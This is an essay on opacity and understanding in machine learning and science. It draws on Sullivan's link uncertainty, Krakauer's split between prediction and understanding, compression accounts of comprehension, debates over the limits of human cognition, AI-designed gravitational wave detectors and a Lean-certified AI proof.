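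Tracing a single token through a large language model by hand would take about 2,000 years, but only because there are so many steps. Each one is a multiplication or addition that anyone could check. How well people can understand the model therefore depends a lot on how many of those steps are relevant. An engineer can explain the pressure in a tyre from the temperature, volume and amount of air, without following a single molecule. Similarly, the modular addition network has about 227,000 parameters, yet a four-step method accounts for nearly everything it does.

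Size alone therefore can't establish that a network is essentially opaque. That would require showing that no list of steps short enough for a person to learn accounts for the network's behaviour. Nobody has shown this for any large network, but nobody has produced such a list for one either. Which steps are relevant also depends on the question. A few may be enough to explain why a model refused one loan, but ruling out every dangerous behaviour may require nearly all of them.

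### Three networks, equally opaque

Humphreys' definition concerns what people know about a model, whereas Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks what they can understand about the world by using one. She argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the patterns in a model to what happens in the world.

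Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed every coin to stay in a local minority. By itself, the model shows only how segregation *could* arise. Explaining a real city also requires evidence that people there move for such reasons. Researchers first tested this many years later and found limited support.

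Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking its patterns to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Extensive, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| 78 medical conditions, from patients' records | Partial, since some patterns may reflect doctors' earlier decisions |
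| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak, since it partly relies on grooming and styles of photograph |

The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of more than 700,000 people and was 15% more accurate than competing models. But it was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the network could learn little about a patient from the fact that they had been tested. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use the network to form hypotheses, but not yet to explain why people become ill. The third network's developers hoped it would support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. Accurate predictions based on hairstyles and camera angles would not be evidence for that theory.

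The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence about the world matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity is the same in all three cases. A better test would compare an opaque model with a transparent one when the science behind both is equally well established. Planetary motion comes close to such a test. People can learn the law of gravity from Newton's formula but could not have learned it from the transformer that predicted orbits.

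Sullivan could reply that nobody knew whether the transformer's patterns corresponded to forces, so the link was uncertain after all. But that would mean people have to learn something about a model's insides before they can connect it to the world. She partly accepts this, because she thinks people who know only a model's inputs and outputs will have quite a limited understanding. They need at least a rough idea of what it responds to, for instance from a saliency map. This highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, and can reveal that a program for telling wolves from dogs is relying on the snow.

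The disagreement is about how much of a model people need to understand, and Sullivan argues that they need to understand less than most philosophers had assumed. This is convincing for moles, where dermatology supplies most of the explanation, but less so where a model has found something that no existing science covers, because there is little independent evidence to link the finding to.

### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

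David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, thinks that prediction and understanding have separated. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his 2020 essay, scientific instruments once deepened our understanding, but neural networks now often predict well in ways that nobody can explain. The separation is not entirely new. The University of Toronto's *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?* describes how people made predictions for more than a thousand years with Ptolemy's methods, which put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions.

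Krakauer also makes the stronger suggestion that accurate forecasts and elegant explanations may be fundamentally incompatible for complex systems, according to *Prediction and Understanding Cannot Both Be Maximized in Complex Systems*, an AI-assisted summary of his views. He calls a system complex if its shortest description grows with the system. The history of a billion people, for example, takes far longer to describe than the history of a thousand, whereas the description of a perfect crystal hardly grows as atoms are added. A theory of a complex system that is short enough to grasp has to leave out most of the system, and it can't use what it leaves out to make predictions. Suzuki and Wang's theorem on explanation length expresses a similar trade-off.

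The claim is plausible for predictions that depend on the details, but many don't. An insurer can forecast next year's deaths in a large population quite well while knowing almost nothing about any one person. People can also use one model to predict something and another to explain it. Meteorologists, for example, forecast with a large simulation and explain the result with a few ideas about fronts and pressure. But people who do this can't be sure that the short explanation covers everything behind the forecast.

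People can also understand a system they cannot predict. Hosni and Vulpiani (2020), in *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, observe that a chaotic system can follow a short law even though its starting conditions have no short description. The insect population, for example, follows a one-line rule, but a small error in this year's count grows about 1.6-fold a year on average, or tens of billions of times over 50 years. Forecasting year 50 to within 1% would require knowing this year's population to 12 or 13 decimal places.

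People may lose something if they settle for prediction without understanding. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Krakauer and Christopher Kempes argue that science seeks understanding as well as useful results. They compare it to chess and marathons, which people still enjoy although machines play better chess and cars are faster than runners. But people run marathons for the sake of running, whereas a patient wants to be cured and may not care whether anyone understands how the cure works.

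*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives more practical reasons. Scientists who understand a theory can find its errors, tell when it will break down and apply its ideas in other fields. If AI systems produced theories that nobody could comprehend, scientists might depend on AI to explain the theories as well as generate them. That worry applies even to someone who values science only for its results, because a track record doesn't help with finding errors or noticing changed conditions.

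### Comprehension as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, wrote that "comprehension is compression". On this view, a theory is like a computer program that reproduces the observations. A program as long as the list of observations explains nothing, and the shorter the program is, the more we understand.

Planetary motion again provides the standard example. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for about two decades. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Brahe could predict where Mars would soon be by interpolating in his data but had no principled grasp of the pattern. Johannes Kepler replaced the lists with elliptical orbits and three laws. In the notation that Queloz and Beckmann use, a model M compresses data D if

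L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits, L(D|M) is the length of whatever the model fails to predict, and L(D) is the length of the raw data. Take 10,000 recorded positions at 30 bits each, or 300,000 bits. If the laws and orbits took 2,000 bits and correcting each prediction took 6, the total would be only 62,000 bits. The corrections get shorter as the predictions improve, since L(D|M) is the model's total log loss in bits.

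Queloz and Beckmann reject Chaitin's identification of understanding with compression. Copying Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also have shortened it, but nobody would have understood the planets any better, and the shorthand would not have helped anyone predict the position of Mars. In their view, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected. Such a model makes people competent in new situations because it lets them predict what will happen. They don't need to store separately what they can predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

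Queloz and Beckmann also ask why human understanding is so *very* compressed. Accuracy alone would favour ever more complicated models. Limited memory pushes the other way, but it doesn't explain why people want a few elegant principles. They attribute this to social life. An expert has to demonstrate understanding quickly to be trusted, and a teacher has to get it across in conversation. In both cases a short set of principles works best. They write the goal as finding the model with the lowest value of

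L(future data | M) + λL(M)

where λ is the price of length, much as in CORELS. A system trained only for accuracy has no need to win anyone's trust or teach anyone, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts very well but is too complicated to read.

This is a good explanation of why Chaitin's saying fits Kepler so well and neural networks so badly. The claim about social pressure is harder to test, because human understanding has never developed without conversation. It suggests that developers might get more readable models by training them to teach. Schut and colleagues did something related by keeping only the AlphaZero concepts that a weaker network could learn, though they selected these concepts after training. But natural language autoencoders are rewarded in training for conveying information in English, and many of their claims are still false,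 so the pressure to communicate must come from a listener who can tell whether the message is true.

### Does human comprehension have a fixed ceiling?

Even a short theory might be impossible for any human to understand. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't give it an understanding of that theory. A rat, for example, will never understand prime numbers. Humans are also animals with a particular kind of brain, so it would be surprising if we could understand every theory. McGinn thought the link between brain and consciousness might be one thing we can't understand.

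The linguist Noam Chomsky holds a similar view, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *the mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020). Critics call it mysterianism, but he would rather call it truism. His main example is Newton's gravity. Scientists of the time hoped to explain nature as a machine whose parts push one another, but gravity acts across empty space, an idea Newton himself found absurd. In Chomsky's account, scientists never made this intelligible, and they lowered their aim from understanding the world to finding theories they could understand.

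The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and suitable tools. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can run any program that another computer can. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for that with computers and notebooks.

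Universality of this kind means that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of any program, but they could do that without understanding it. To understand a language model, they would also need an explanation they could break into familiar chunks, and Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that one exists. Deutsch might answer that a model without such an explanation isn't explicable at all, but that would make his claim true almost by definition.

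McGinn's argument also has a gap. Unlike the rat, people have language, algebra and the ability to build on what others have worked out, which helps them get past the limits of working memory. Newton's gravity can be read as an example of progress, since students now learn it without much distress. Nobody can produce a clear example of a theory closed to humans, because anyone who could state and recognise it would already have grasped part of it.

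This dispute has limited practical importance for people who use predictive models, because Deutsch's claim holds only "given enough time." If an explanation takes 10,000 years to learn, no one alive can learn it, even if people could understand every part of it. The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* argues that we are unlikely to truly understand even our own brains, because knowledge about the brain would have to be finite, and we would need both access to it and the means to understand it.

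### Fifty detector designs

People can also begin with a result they don't understand and work out the reasons later. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) had a computer design instruments for detecting gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The existing LIGO detectors send laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compare the light that returns.

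The researchers described a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters by up to 187 adjustable numbers, so that different settings gave different instruments. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the program had found 50 designs that did better in simulation than a planned successor to LIGO, even after they had tuned that successor for the same task. One design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect these events about four times as far away and, because volume grows with the cube of distance, observe up to 69 times as many.

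At this point the researchers knew that the designs worked, at least in a simulation based on known physics, but not why. They then studied several of the best, most of which feed laser light into the arms from the side. The design for detecting a broad range of events uses two 36-watt lasers, while the human design uses one 152-watt laser. Their light reaches two exits with opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave reaches both with the same sign. If a mirror closes one exit, the laser light cancels at the other and the signals add. A physicist can understand this trick and use it in another instrument, which would hardly have been possible with just a list of 187 numbers.

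The search program had made the job easier by repeatedly removing parts that had no effect on sensitivity. The researchers also had a complete theory of light, so they only had to find out how familiar effects combined.

According to Newsroom America, Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. Wengenmayr notes in *Artificial Inspiration* that physicists have so far used AI mostly where a black box doesn't get in the way of understanding.

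### A certified proof and a theorem nobody can survey

Mathematicians can sometimes know that an AI's result is true without relying on the AI's track record. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using an AI system, which found the proof on the third day of a run. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the theorem limits the advantage of quantum computers. On most random inputs, they can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

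The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to understand the AI or even the proof to know that the theorem is true. No later change in conditions can make it false. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have since gone through the proof and understood why the theorem is true.

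Predictions about the world rarely come with a certificate like this. A laboratory can check a predicted protein structure, at some expense, but a court has to wait to see whether a defendant reoffends.

A community can also know something that no single member can survey. The proof that classifies all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages by about 100 authors. Hardly anyone could check it all, so each mathematician relies on colleagues for most of it. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a writer who argues that if the justification for our beliefs lies in machines that no mind can comprehend, then knowledge can't consist of what is in people's minds. The classification suggests that this was already partly true before such machines, because its justification is spread across many people's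 minds and many written pages.

The classification still differs from an opaque network, because someone has understood each part of it and can answer questions about it. An opaque network may have parts that nobody has ever understood, so even the community as a whole knows only that the network's predictions tend to be right. Mathematicians take this difference seriously. The experts on the classification are growing old, and a small group has spent decades writing a shorter proof so that younger mathematicians can learn it.
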